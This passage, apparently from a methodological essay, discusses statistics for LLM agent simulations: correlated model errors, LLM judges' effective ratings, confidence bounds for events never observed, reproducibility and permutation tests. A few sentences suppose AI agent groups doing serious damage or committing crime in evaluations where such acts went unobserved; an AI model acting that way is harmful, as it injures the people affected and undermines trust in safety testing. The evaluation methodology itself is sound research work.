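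Errors can correlate even when nothing connects the people or agents that make them. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and anyone gets them right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are misleading, and anyone gets them right only 10 per cent of the time. The errors of two strangers answering separately would then correlate at 0.64. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how the comparison allows for difficulty, and on which models and questions it includes. Begin and colleagues used questions built around popular misconceptions and had no human comparison, so a ρ of 0.70 doesn't prove that models are more alike than people. They have better evidence that training contributes, because ρ in the Tulu 3 family rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after a stage that taught the model to favour preferred answers.

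Using models from different companies may not add many independent observations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Some of this correlation must reflect events that surprised everyone, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training. But the same result in three such models should not count as three independent confirmations.

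The same problem affects language models that judge transcripts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven open models rate each item ten times. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Asking the same judge again mostly repeats its errors, so checking a sample by hand would be more useful.

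### Events that never happened

If an event never occurs in n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without the event | Upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single run without bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that such behaviour is rare. The Claude town in Emergence World had no crime, but crime could still occur in as many as 95 per cent of such towns. Anthropic ran its three-agent conflict 120 times per model, so an act that never occurred in those episodes could still occur in up to 2.5 per cent of similar ones. Counting all 360 agents separately would lower the bound to 0.8 per cent, but that would be too low if agents in the same episode tend to act alike.

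A bound of 2.5 per cent may not be reassuring. If 10,000 groups of agents met this situation every day and 1 per cent of them did serious damage, there would be 100 incidents a day. Yet at that rate, an experiment with 120 runs would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing no incidents.

The bound also applies only to the situations the researcher sampled. Suppose 2 per cent of the prompts that users might write always trigger a behaviour and the rest never do. A researcher who runs one randomly chosen prompt 120 times has a 98 per cent chance of missing the behaviour, compared with 9 per cent for one who runs 120 randomly chosen prompts once each. Varied prompts are therefore usually more useful for finding rare events than repeated runs of the same prompt.

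### Why a repeat may give a different result

Random sampling makes runs differ even when nothing else has changed. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but repeated runs may then add no information. In one of Zheng and colleagues' control conditions, agents divided a budget at temperature zero, and all three runs produced identical text, so they count as only one observation. Temperature zero does not guarantee an exact repeat, however, because the way a provider groups and routes requests can change the output.

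The model may change too. When Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek, they requested "deepseek-chat" for the runs with discussion and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the control runs, and did not record the exact versions, so any difference between those runs could come from the model rather than the discussion. Companies also withdraw models, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the July attack, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Open models avoid both problems if researchers keep the exact files. The study by He and colleagues used an open model partly for this reason, and Zhang and Martinez recorded the exact version of each of theirs.

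Published descriptions often leave out details of the scaffold. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations and asked whether an independent programmer could rebuild each from the paper and its linked material. In 77 per cent of cases they could not determine how the software built prompts or extracted the agent's choice from its reply. No paper fully specified its main call to the model.

The original naming game prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player in their version, all 20 runs settled on M, instead of 7 of 20, and they converged about three times faster. The original paper states the observer instruction, but a reader could easily miss it. With six other changes, such as to the order of past interactions, between 30 and 55 per cent of runs settled on M, and 20 runs are too few to distinguish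 these results from the baseline. Downes and colleagues also used a newer model than the original study, so their test shows how sensitive their own version is, not that the earlier finding was wrong.

Choices made after seeing the results cause a different kind of failure. Agents are cheap to run, so a researcher can try many prompts, measures and ways of excluding runs in an afternoon. If a treatment has no effect and the researcher tests it in 20 independent ways, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5 per cent level. Someone who repeats only that test will probably find no significant effect.

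### Remedies and how often researchers use them

Vaccaro recommends preregistering the plan, which prevents researchers from choosing the measure after seeing the results. Zheng and colleagues fixed the design of their solitary-reasoning condition before looking at its results, but did not register the questionnaire as their main measure with anyone outside the project.

Testing several prompts or settings is more common, though often limited. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) found that 20 of 21 papers included a check of whether results were sensitive to the prompt, model or settings, but nine varied only one of these. Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests ideas, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a cause, and the strongest when it informs policy.

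Repeated runs are less common in long simulations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work. Its simulation covered 30 days of a technology forum and ran 30 times from different random starting points, which allowed a confidence interval around every measure.

The simplest way to account for interaction between agents within a run is to average each run and compare the averages. Zheng and colleagues did this for eight runs with discussion and five without. In one scenario, all eight discussion averages were higher than all five control averages. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, so a split this extreme has a p-value of 1/1,287, or 0.0008. Thirteen observations were enough to detect the difference because it was large and consistent.

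In a permutation test with three runs per condition, the six runs can be divided into two equal groups in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, however large the difference between conditions. With four runs per condition, the smallest possible value is 0.03, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Zheng and colleagues had three runs per condition for several comparisons and rightly call one of them exploratory.

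Researchers with a fixed budget can often get more independent observations by running smaller groups. If the within-group correlation ρ stayed at 0.8, 240 agents would be equivalent to about 12 independent observations in groups of 24, and 48 in groups of six. Smaller groups are unsuitable for testing claims about large groups, because some behaviour, such as the formation of conventions, can depend on population size.

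Mixing models within each run makes the agents less alike, but each run is still only one observation of that particular mixture. To support a claim about AI agents in general, a researcher needs separate runs for many models, and preferably for some mixtures as well. The analysis should treat the model as a source of variation, so that 1,000 runs of one model don't outweigh 20 runs of another.

When a paper includes complete records, readers can correct its count of independent observations. Zheng and colleagues published the average for every run in their main comparison, so readers can redo the test. In an enlarged audit of 576 studies, Zhou and colleagues could not judge some studies on every principle because the papers omitted the necessary information. If a paper reports only an overall rate for 240 agents, without showing which agents shared a run, readers cannot tell whether the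 rate rests on 240 observations or ten.
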